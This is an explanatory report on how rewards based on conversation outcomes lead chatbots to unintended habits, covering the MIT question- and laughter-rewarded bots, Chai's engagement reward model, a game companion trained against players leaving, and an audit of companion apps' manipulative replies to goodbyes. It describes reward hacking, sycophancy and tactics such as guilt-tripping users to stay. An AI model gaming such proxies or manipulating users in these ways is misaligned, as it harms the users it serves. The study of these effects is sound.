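# Unintended conversational strategies in chatbots trained on conversation outcomes

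## How a conversation becomes a reward

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. A model first learns from a very large body of existing text. Developers then train it further, and some of this training uses information from conversations, such as how long people keep talking, whether they get what they came for, and which button they press under a reply. This can make a chatbot more useful, but it can also reinforce recurring ways of conducting a conversation that the developer did not ask for, such as ending every message with a question or ending the conversation before the user has finished. This report calls these *unintended strategies*.

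*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user when this makes the answer less accurate or goes against the user's interest. *Therapy-style talk* is reassuring users, naming their feelings, or advising rest and calm when they did not ask for it. A chatbot may show either habit for reasons unrelated to conversation outcomes, since flattery and comfort also appear in the text it first learned from. Attributing a habit to a reward therefore requires some knowledge of how the reward works.

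The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to each possible reply. It writes a reply, a scoring procedure gives that reply a number (the *reward*), and an update adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in nearly these terms, and adds that the company combines several differently weighted reward signals for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them.

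A score counts as high only relative to other scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of the update, in which the policy writes a group of replies to the same message and the update compares each score with the group's average. A reply that scores 4 becomes more likely if the average is 3 and less likely if the average is 5. Because the score covers the whole reply, the update can also make a greeting or closing line more likely even if it didn't contribute to the score. Over many replies, these accidental effects mostly cancel out, but a feature that appears often enough in above-average replies will become more common, whatever the reason for the association.

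### One reply or a whole exchange

In the standard setup described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. This setup is poorly suited to some good conversational behaviour. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. A direct answer usually looks better than a question to a rater who sees only that turn. To tell whether asking for details would have led to a better answer, the rater would need to see the user's response and how the chatbot used it.

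*Multi-turn reinforcement learning* trains on whole exchanges, so a reply gets credit for what happens later. *UserRL* (2025) compares several ways of assigning that credit, including giving every turn the same reward and "reward-to-go", which credits each turn with the rewards that follow it, discounted by how many turns away they are. If a conversation has four replies and earns one point at the end, reward-to-go with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn credits the replies with about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An early clarifying question can therefore get credit for a good outcome it helped produce, but an early question with no purpose also gets credit if the conversation happens to end well or if the point was awarded for length.

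Training on whole conversations requires someone for the chatbot to talk to, and real users are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user during training and, in many set-ups, also supplies the reward.

The rewards are *conversation outcomes*, which a system can measure from the exchange or from the user's reaction. The simplest is length, measured by the number of messages or by whether the user writes again. Another is task success. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward for customer conversations stays at zero until the customer completes a task, has an issue resolved or buys something. Outcomes also include ratings, such as stars, thumbs up and thumbs down. The user's mood is harder to measure, so systems infer it from laughter, the wording of messages or a simulated user's report of its own state. Lambert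 mentions a looser group of signals, which he calls implicit feedback, such as asking for a new reply, closing the tab or writing an angry message.

Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the developer wants. People may talk for a long time, for example, because they enjoy it or because they cannot get a straight answer. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical course. Early in training, higher scores do go with better replies. Later, optimisation pushes the policy towards replies unlike those the scorer learned from, and the score comes to depend mainly on superficial signs of quality. Lambert points out that this differs from memorising the training examples. The policy gets better at the proxy in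 new conversations too, but the proxy was never quite the right thing to measure.

### Learning a reward from preferences

For ratings and other matters of taste, developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which replies people prefer or respond well to, and use its score as the reward. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The data are mostly pairs: two replies to the same message, and a rater's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

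P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If A scores one point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A preference that raters share ends up in the reward model's scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when this happens for agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They consider every pair in which one reply agrees and the other corrects, convert the raters' preference for the agreeing reply to log-odds, and average across pairs. If the average is positive, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits the preferences, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction. The average can be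 negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they favour the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction. They conjecture that raters lean towards agreement because it feels supportive, or because some raters hold the same mistaken belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also assumes that bias in raters' preferences passes into the reward model and grows in training, but it examines a source of bias other than agreement with the user.

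Some developers replace the raters or the reward model with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or classifies another model's replies. This is cheaper, but the reward then reflects the judge's leanings instead of the raters'.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

A policy that chases reward without limit tends to break down. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and easy-to-follow mathematics with wildly wrong answers. Most RLHF training as of 2026 therefore includes a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the original model's probabilities. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over replies the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one. It is zero when nothing has changed. With a penalty of weight b, training maximises

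average reward − b × KL(new policy, original policy)

and a large b keeps the policy close to where it started.

This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a proof that fits in a few lines. Treat the new probabilities as free numbers that must add up to 1, differentiate, and set the result to zero. The logarithm of each new probability then equals the logarithm of the original one, plus reward / b, plus a constant. So

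new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / b)

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

Small biases in the reward matter because the weighting is exponential. Suppose the original model uses the phrase "What a thoughtful question" in 1% of its replies, and the phrase adds one point to a reply's reward whatever else the reply contains. If b is 0.2, the weight of replies with the phrase is multiplied by exp(1 / 0.2) = exp(5), or about 148. Their weight rises from 0.01 to 1.48 while the weight of all other replies stays at 0.99, so the phrase now appears in 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) of replies, or about 60%. Other differences between replies don't change this result if they are independent of the phrase, because they multiply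 both weights equally.

The penalty keeps the phrase from spreading to every reply. At 60%, the phrase has added 0.59 points to the average reward and about 0.42 to the KL penalty. At 100%, the gain would be 0.99 and the penalty 0.92, leaving a smaller net gain. But the stopping point depends heavily on b. The phrase reaches only 2.7% of replies at b = 1 and more than 99% at b = 0.1. A one-point advantage corresponds to raters preferring the phrase in 73 of 100 comparisons, so a moderate preference is enough. Raters saw only two replies at a time, so nobody asked them whether they would like to read the phrase in most replies.

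Shapira and colleagues' general result adds two qualifications. First, a behaviour's growth depends on the share of replies that already show it multiplied by the share that do not, so training has little to amplify if the model almost never does it. Second, under strong optimisation, a behaviour's average reward can be a poor guide to its growth, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few replies with extreme scores. All of this describes an ideal optimum, which real training runs approximate with imperfect reward models and a limited number of steps.

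*Best-of-N selection* applies the same pressure without training the model. The system generates N replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. If replies containing the phrase from the example always scored highest, the phrase would appear whenever at least one candidate contained it, which is 15% of the time for N = 16 and 63% for N = 100.

Shapira and colleagues used this kind of selection to test their account. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then selected the best of N replies from a standard model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. These opposite trends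 are stronger evidence than the 30–40% figure, which may not carry over to ordinary use because the replies behind it came from models instructed to agree or to correct.

### Three routes from proxy to style

Consider a chatbot that has taken to ending its messages with a question. A reward could have produced this in at least three ways.

A developer who wants an attentive chatbot might add a fraction of a point to the reward for each question mark, and the policy then produces more question marks. More generally, the policy produces a feature that the reward counts, either directly or through a close correlate such as reply length. Wang and colleagues call this feature-level exploitation and regard it as the most common kind of exploitation. Developers can find it fairly easily because they can read the reward formula.

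Alternatively, the raters or the LLM judge may slightly prefer replies that end with a question because those replies seem interested, even though no one is counting questions. Training then exploits the judge's bias. The developer did not choose the feature and may discover it only by reading high-scoring replies. The line between these two routes is not sharp. Wang and colleagues classify sycophancy as a surface feature, while Shapira and colleagues trace it to the preferences of the people who judge. The source matters more to someone trying to correct the habit, because removing a term from the reward formula does not change what raters prefer.

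The remaining possibility is that the policy changes what the user says, feels or knows, and this raises the reward. For example, a question invites an answer, which lengthens the conversation and raises a reward for length even though no one has scored the question itself. A reward for good mood can rise because the user's problem is solved or because the user has stopped thinking about it. A satisfaction rating can rise because the user does not know that the answer was wrong. The scheme of Wang and colleagues has no class for this; the nearest is "environment-level" exploitation, where a system tampers with the tools, logs or tests that measure it. A chatbot's user is both the person the system should serve and part of how the system is measured. Checking the scores for errors may not reveal the problem, because the scores can be accurate: the user did stay, and did feel better.

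### What would show that a reward caused a habit

The case is strong when the habit grows during training, it does not appear without that reward, and an independent measure of quality stalls or falls.

To test whether a habit grew during training, researchers save copies of the model at intervals, give each copy the same set of messages, and count how often the habit appears. An increase shows that the original model did not already have the habit to the same degree. It does not show that the reward caused the increase, because a training run usually changes several things at once.

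To show that the reward caused a habit, researchers need a comparison run with the same starting model, messages and number of steps, but without that reward. If the habit still appears, something else produced it. A run that keeps the reward and adds a penalty for the habit is weaker evidence, because developers could presumably suppress the habit whatever its cause. It also helps to measure in advance whether the reward favours the habit, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement, because this gives researchers a prediction that could turn out false.

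Measuring quality helps distinguish reward hacking from good habits that the reward may also cause. If a chatbot learns to ask for a missing date before booking a flight, for example, quality should rise along with the reward. Baldo and colleagues treat a lower score on an outside benchmark as the signal of reward hacking when the reward keeps rising. This requires a benchmark that is independent of the reward. If similar LLM judges produce both, they may favor the same phrases, and the benchmark will not show the decline in quality.

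Few deployed systems allow all of this. Companies rarely publish intermediate copies of a model or comparison runs. They do have the *A/B test*, in which users randomly get one of two versions of a system. A good A/B test can establish that the new version makes people talk longer or rate replies higher, but if the versions differ in several ways, the test cannot show which difference was responsible. People outside the company have less evidence. They can document that a chatbot keeps doing something, and even date its appearance to a particular release, but they may not be able to tell whether the cause was a change of reward, a change in the example conversations used for training, or a new line in the chatbot's standing instructions.

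## The MIT chatbots rewarded for laughter, questions and long conversations

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested several of these rewards before ChatGPT existed. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) describes their first experiment. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a repeat with about three times as much data. The researchers trained otherwise similar chatbots on different rewards and then let new people talk to them, a comparison that is rarely possible with deployed systems.

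The chatbots were far weaker than today's. The main model had 76.6 million parameters, used only the last five messages as context, and wrote at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Models of this kind struggled to stay on a topic for even a few turns. Before any reinforcement learning, users rated the main model's conversation quality at 2.65 out of 7. The experiments can therefore show how a reward changes a simple language model, but the size of the effects and the exact habits the chatbots learned may not be the same in modern systems.

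### Training on a fixed record of conversations

The group first trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, without reinforcement learning. They put the chatbots online and recorded what people wrote to them. Users could vote individual replies up or down. This produced 46,061 pairs of user input and reply, of which 45,179 remained after the group removed one-character responses, profanity and invalid inputs.

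The reinforcement learning was *offline*, meaning the policy learned from this record without talking to anyone during training. This let the researchers inspect a bot before the public used it, but it created a technical problem. Their method, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each possible next token will bring, and the policy favours tokens with high estimates. Most of the 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary never appeared at a given point in the recorded conversations, so many of the estimates were little better than guesses. A policy that picks the token with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. Training on live conversations would correct this, because the bot would try the token, get a poor response and lower its estimate. Offline training can't make that correction.

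Jaques and colleagues used two remedies. They added a KL penalty, which kept the policy close to the original model. They also computed each estimate of future reward five times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest result.

They wrote formulas for 30 candidate rewards. Five kinds matter most here:

- **Laughter.** The number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's response.
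- **Sentiment.** A separate model predicts which of 64 emojis would suit a message, and happier emojis give a higher score. The group applied this both to the user's messages and to the bot's own.
- **Questions.** Half a point if the bot's reply contains a word such as "what" or "why", and half a point if it contains a question mark.
- **Repetition.** A penalty for repeating words, either within a reply or across the conversation.
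- **Conversation length.** In a conversation of N turns, the message at turn n earns γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is the discount factor.

With γ at 0.5, the value the group used in training, the length formula gives most of the credit to the messages just before the user left. In a 20-turn conversation, a message at turn 19 earns 10 points and one at turn 10 earns about 0.02. A remark at turn 3 that persuaded a bored user to stay would earn almost nothing.

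To choose among the 30 candidates, the group checked which ones scored higher on replies that users had voted up. The final mix had eight parts, each with a weight of 0.10 or 0.15: the user's sentiment and laughter, two measures of similarity between the user's message and the bot's, the bot's own sentiment and questions, and the two repetition penalties. The case for including questions is doubtful, because the appendix does not list them among the bot behaviours associated with users' votes. But the group also had a reason from psychology to include them, since asking questions is part of listening well.

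### The bot that only asked questions

Without the KL penalty, the bot exploited the question reward by asking only questions, and every message was the maximum length. In the published sample, a user asks what's up and the bot answers with a string of fragments, beginning with "where did you get??" and continuing with "how do you work for you".

Two things seem to have gone wrong. The first is reward hacking. The formula checks for a question word and a question mark, so "how do you work for you?" gets the same full point as a sensible question. The second is the problem with offline estimates, which would explain why the language became incoherent. The length of the messages is harder to explain. The question formula gives no points for extra words, so the length probably came from the estimation errors or from another part of the reward.

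With the KL penalty, the sample replies are fluent, and the bot no longer asks a question every time. The question reward also did much less harm under the penalty. Users gave a bot trained with the penalty on the question reward alone a total rating of 14.05, in the middle of the range for bots trained on a single reward.

Some of the same researchers found the question exploit again with a different training method. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, had each bot talk to a fixed copy of itself, which let it try new replies during training. The reward again required a question word and a question mark. A bot trained with a standard algorithm that adjusted it word by word soon began repeating a single question. People who later talked to this bot rated its quality 2.39 out of 7, the lowest of the ten bots compared.

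A bot trained on the same reward got the highest score, 3.27. Its algorithm also adjusted an earlier step, in which the network forms a numerical summary of the whole reply before choosing any words. Repeating a question was an easy way to earn the reward, but whether a bot learned to do it depended on the algorithm. This makes it hard to predict a habit from the reward formula alone, even when the formula is this simple.

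### Laughter and supportive talk

Jaques and colleagues report that bots trained to make users laugh became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the other bots. The reward was based only on laughter in the user's message, so the bots were not directly rewarded for supportive wording.

The group measured the change with lists of phrases. The "supportive" list includes "you're not alone", "it will get better", "keep your head up" and an invitation to vent. The "cheerful" list has more ordinary expressions, such as "happy", "glad" and "looking forward". There are also lists for politeness and compliments. The researchers wrote these lists after training because they had noticed the bots' language shifting in this direction, so the measure confirms an impression they already had.

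The researchers don't explain why rewarding laughter led to supportive replies. One plausible reason is that people type "haha" or "lol" to be friendly as well as when something is funny, and a very small model can produce a warm stock phrase more easily than a joke. Warm replies may therefore have received more laughter than jokes did in the recorded conversations.

The bots were trained on the same data with different rewards, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that the laughter reward helped make its bot more cheerful and supportive. It was not the only cause, though, because all the bots trained on signals of this kind in the 2019 experiment changed in the same way, and the laughter bot changed the most. Some of the shift may have come from the recorded conversations or from something the rewards had in common.

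This reassurance is an early behavior similar to therapy-style talk, and a reward based on the user's apparent mood encouraged it. But the phrase counts don't record whether anyone had asked for comfort. "It will get better" counts the same after a bereavement as after a remark about the weather, and only the second would be therapy-style talk. Saying "great" and "happy" a lot is also cheerful, which is very different from treating the user as a patient. The lists contain no advice to rest or calm down, and hardly anything that names the user's feelings.

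Users do not seem to have found the laughter bot especially caring. They rated its empathy 3.08 out of 7, the same as the untuned bot's. When the group repeated the test with a somewhat better starting model, the laughter bot scored 3.20 and the untuned bot 3.45.

The change in tone also occurs in larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 70-billion-parameter model at Meta for replies likely to earn a heart emoji, and its tone became more "positive and bubbly". It also said needless goodbyes and asked about half as many follow-up questions, so rewarding a model for pleasing users can reduce questions as well as increase them.

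### How people rated the bots

For the main test, 80 paid online workers gave 600 ratings, each after a conversation of at least six turns. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35. The researchers also scored the users' own messages for positive reactions such as laughter and good mood. The last column below gives that score in standard deviations from the average.

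| Bot | Total rating | Diversity | Positive reactions from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without KL penalty | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Variant of Q-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty lowered the bot's score by 7.33 points. The best version with the penalty, which also used the cautious estimates, recovered 3.48 of those points. It still scored well below the untuned bot, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

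This is a clear case of reward hacking. Users laughed more and wrote more positively to the bots with the KL penalty than to the untuned bot, which the rewards were designed to encourage, but they rated the conversations lower, as the last column shows. The variant in the bottom row got the most positive reactions in the table and lost almost five points. Among the bots trained on a single reward, the one rewarded for its own positive sentiment drew the most positive reactions and had the lowest total, 12.05. Perhaps people return good wishes out of politeness, whatever they think of the conversation.

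Repetition is the most likely reason for the low ratings. Even with the KL penalty, the ratings were 3.85 points short, and 1.40 of those points were in diversity, the largest gap on any of the five scales. The reinforcement-learned bots also repeated themselves more than the untuned one, both within replies and across conversations, even though the two repetition penalties made up 30% of the reward's weight. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the record of conversations was too small, and that the bots limited themselves to the few kinds of exchange that had earned high rewards in it.

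The results for bots trained on a single reward support this explanation. The bot trained only to avoid repetition scored 15.48, close enough to the untuned bot's 16.03 that the difference could be chance. The bots trained on other single rewards scored lower. But each score comes from 40 ratings, with a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so the order of the bots in the middle means little.

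Users' votes were also a poor reward. A bot trained directly on them earned no more upvotes than the others. Although the group had encouraged people to vote, they did so too rarely to give the bot much to learn from. Jaques and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer signals such as sentiment, which every message provides. In their own experiments, however, the bots learned to produce those signals without becoming better to talk to.

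### Conversation length as a proxy

The 2019 experiment included conversation length in its reward, with a weight of about 0.12. The 2020 mix of rewards left length out because it was no higher for replies that users had voted up. The same was true of a measure of how specific the reply was. In 2019, a reward for getting users to write more words had also failed to carry over to new users.

The group found no support for the usual argument for rewarding length, that people stay because they like the replies, in the one check it could make. Good conversations could still have lasted longer without this showing up in the votes, because each vote concerned a single reply, while the formula took the length of the whole conversation and spread it unevenly over the replies, as described above. Votes were also scarce, and many of the conversations were with weak bots.

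The MIT researchers also trained a bot on conversation length alone, using the better starting model. Its total rating was 13.57, against 18.59 for the untuned version. All eight single-reward bots in that test lost at least three points, and four others scored about as low as the length bot or lower, so this result is not evidence that length is an especially bad reward.

Saleh and colleagues required users to chat for at least three turns, then let them stop whenever they liked, and recorded chat length as a sign of engagement. Of the ten bots trained on a single reward, the one that kept repeating the same question had the longest chats, at 12.98 on average, and the lowest quality rating. A bot trained to avoid repetition had the shortest chats, at 10.66, and the second-highest quality rating. When the group's favoured algorithm produced longer chats in another comparison, they suggested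 that users were more interested and engaged, but the question bot's results show that this inference is unsafe.

Later work with a larger model found that choosing replies to get a response can also make a bot less pleasant. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had a bot generate 20 candidate replies and send the one most likely to get any answer. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, while human judges liked the replies no better than before. Selecting replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words instead halved the controversial replies. Conversation length still appealed to companies that sell companionship, since they can measure it for every user without a survey.

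## Companion apps and game characters rewarded for keeping users talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company made these chats longer in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They assume that people who find a bot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. The bot ran on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had trained further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

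### How Chai chose its replies

The company's main measure was *mean conversation length*, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. If D is a set of conversations and |C| is the number of user messages in conversation C, then

mean conversation length = (1 / |D|) × (sum of |C| over every conversation C in D)

A few very long conversations made this average unstable. On 25 October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. As a result, a change that lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 150 removes it from the average and lowers the score. The gains they report come from short and medium conversations, so we can't tell from them whether the heaviest users talked for even longer.

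Chai trained a reward model on its users' behaviour to choose between possible replies. The training data were 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the bot and labelled automatically. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages. With K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation counted as failures and all earlier ones as successes. Another label marked a reply as good if the user did not press the button to request a new one. The reward model, a version of the language model GPT-2, learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation.

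The continuation label doesn't depend on why someone left. If a user leaves because their bus arrives, the bot's last replies count as failures however good they were. Goodbyes are a more serious problem, since wishing the user good night counts as a failure if the user then leaves. Mentioning a secret counts as a success if the user sends two more messages to find out what it is. These results follow from the definition of the label, so nobody at Chai had to intend them.

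Chai used this reward for best-of-N selection, usually with four candidate replies, rather than to train the bot with reinforcement learning. Irvine and colleagues describe this as a first step towards reinforcement learning. Selecting from only four candidates limits how much more common a habit can become. If 1% of candidates contain a plea to stay, at most about 4% of the replies users see will contain one. If 20% do, the share can rise to 59%.

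### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai's A/B tests of the same bot with and without the reward model are good evidence that selection made conversations longer. In the best result for the original bot, a reward model trained on 12 million examples with the continuation label raised mean conversation length by about 51%. A different version of GPT-J with a reward model achieved a 54% increase, but about 17 points of that came from changing the bot.

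In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues claim an increase of up to 70%, more than any single test in the paper shows. They also report that generating 16 candidates instead of four added about 14%. Combining that with the 51% would give roughly 71%, so the 70% may be an estimate for the best settings together.

They also measured *retention*, the share of new users who were still using the app 30 days after their first conversation. The table compares three reward models with the bot that had none.

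| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would have stayed anyway, an increase of 30.3% means that 13 did.

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least, so length was a weak proxy even for Chai's commercial goal. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the combined label may be no better than the one based on the button alone, but its lead over the continuation label is much larger. Rewarding continuation may have raised retention least because people answer a strange or provocative reply and then don't come back the following week. This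 would fit the experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which selecting replies likely to get any answer made a bot more controversial.

Experiments with star ratings had similar results. A reward model that predicted whether users would give the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance, while one that predicted whether they would give at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best-rated ones. The four-star model's weaker result may be partly because 84% of ratings were four stars, so the top rating carried little information.

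The paper does not analyse what the selected replies said. The bot may have become more coherent, flattering, provocative or inclined to ask questions, and any of these could produce longer conversations. Retention rose and users requested another reply less often, which suggests that at least some of the change was an improvement. Chai released the conversations and models, so other researchers can check which kinds of reply score highly.

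### A game companion trained on the chance that the user leaves

Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) later applied a similar idea to the policy itself, using multi-turn reinforcement learning to train a companion for players of an online game. Their paper, *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the games company Tencent.

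The companion was trained in conversations with a simulated user. The group trained the simulated user on real chats between players and game characters, drawn from 3.4 million conversations with 250,000 people. It reads two earlier conversations by one player and imitates that player's style. It starts each message with a marker meaning either "continue" or "stop", and the companion's reward depends on the probability the simulated user gives to "stop". Training on the real chats raised the correlation between the lengths of its conversations and those of real users from −0.46 to 0.74, so it seems to have learned something about when players leave.

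If P is the probability of the stop marker, the reward for the companion's latest reply is

p = the smaller of 2 × α × P and 1

reward = 1 − p

Here α is a strictness setting that starts at 1. If P is 0.2, then p is 0.4 and the reward is 0.6. If the strictness rose to 1.5, p would be 0.6 and the same reply would earn 0.4. In the experiments, strictness rose by 0.02 every ten training steps and reached about 1.2 after 100 steps, which gives a reward of 0.52 in this example. The increase is meant to make the simulated user less patient as the companion improves.

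Peng and colleagues' algorithm also gives early replies credit for what happens later. After each candidate reply, it generates several continuations of the conversation, looking up to five exchanges ahead near the start and only one near the end. The reply's final reward is 30% its own immediate reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of those continuations. A joke with an immediate reward of 0.8 that leads to continuations averaging 0.2 gets 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A question with an immediate reward of 0.6 that leads to continuations averaging 0.7 gets 0.67, so training favours the question.

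Including later rewards corrects for short-sightedness, but they measure the same thing as the immediate one. The formula doesn't distinguish a player who stays because the conversation is good from one who stays out of politeness or because the bot has made leaving awkward.

Peng and colleagues warn that a companion may prolong a conversation with repetitive and meaningless questions, forced retention or directive replies, without improving its content. For example, pleading with the player to stay makes it rude to leave, and a directive gives the player something to do next. They also describe an opposite problem, the "immediate reward trap". A companion that always chooses the most pleasing next reply may never learn what the player cares about, so the conversation ends early.

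### Which side effects the study measured

The results include no counts of repetitive questions, forced retention or directive replies. The nearest measure is the share of distinct word pairs in the companion's language, which rose from 0.920 before reinforcement learning to 0.964 after. This is some evidence against crude repetition, but a bot could still score well by asking a different pointless question each time. In a separate stress test, experts played users who were contradictory, abusive, trying to obtain forbidden content, or at risk of self-harm. The test did not include a user trying to leave, the case in which forced retention would be easiest to see.

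The main safeguard was a set of written instructions that forbid the companion to use "meaningless retention tactics" and list phrases to avoid, such as "Wait" and "Don't rush". The examples are specific enough that the group may have seen earlier versions of the companion use them, although the paper does not report this. The same instructions tell the companion to empathise when a player is unhappy, then ask for details, and to include specific questions in its replies. If the trained companion often sympathises and asks questions, the cause could therefore be the instructions, the reward or both. All the models in the comparison had the same instructions, so counting these features before and after training would have helped to separate the effects of the instructions and the reward.

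The study measured conversation length, which bears on the immediate reward trap. A standard version of the algorithm, without the look-ahead, made conversations slightly longer than they had been before reinforcement learning in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For the largest model on the game data, the average rose from 3.91 exchanges to 4.11 with the standard version and to 5.23 with look-ahead. Optimizing for immediate reward therefore produced a smaller gain in length, and the claim that it ends conversations early rests mainly on one example.

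In that example, the simulated player wishes the world would blow up tomorrow. The companion without look-ahead jokes about watching the fireworks together. The player's probability of leaving is 0.14, so the joke earns a reward of 0.86. In the fuller version of the exchange, the player then says that life isn't worth living. The companion later claims to know the player's office address but cannot give it, and the player leaves. The companion with look-ahead first asks what happened. This earns a lower immediate reward of 0.78, but the player explains that they have been working overtime, and the conversation continues.

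The example illustrates the trap, but a single pair of conversations chosen for the paper cannot show how often it happens. The example also shows a more basic weakness in the reward, which gave a joke told to someone in distress a score of 0.86 because the person was likely to write again.

Peng and colleagues then asked five experts to hold 20 conversations with each model without knowing which model it was. The experts talked to the look-ahead companion for 4.95 exchanges on average, compared with 4.53 for the companion before reinforcement learning. They rated its engagingness at 2.77 out of 4, against 2.79 before. GPT-5, used as an LLM judge, gave it 3.82, up from 3.70. The experts therefore talked about 9% longer to a companion they found no more engaging, which could not have been seen from the LLM judge's scores alone.

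The evidence given is too weak to call this reward hacking. The experts' ratings for consistency and diversity rose slightly, and the paper reports no margins of error for any of these scores.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Forced retention is easier to recognise when a user has said goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined this moment in six commercial apps. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, and were more common in long conversations. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and that a company whose app makes money from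 engagement is tempted to use that moment.

For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and agreed on nearly all of them. Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

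| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues emphasise the average for the first five apps, which is 37.4%. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users meet such replies, because the audit gave every app equal weight and used only very short conversations.

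About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Around a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, or spoke as if the companion could physically stop the user from going. A few ignored the user's goodbye. Some replies fit more than one category.

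This definition of manipulation is broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say simply because they enjoyed the visit. But the classification has support beyond the researchers' own opinion, since members of the public in a later experiment rated all five of the tactics they were shown as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

### Whether the replies kept people talking

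The audit recorded how apps respond to a simulated user, so it could not measure whether those responses work on people. De Freitas and colleagues therefore had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a prepared goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, either a neutral goodbye or one of five taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

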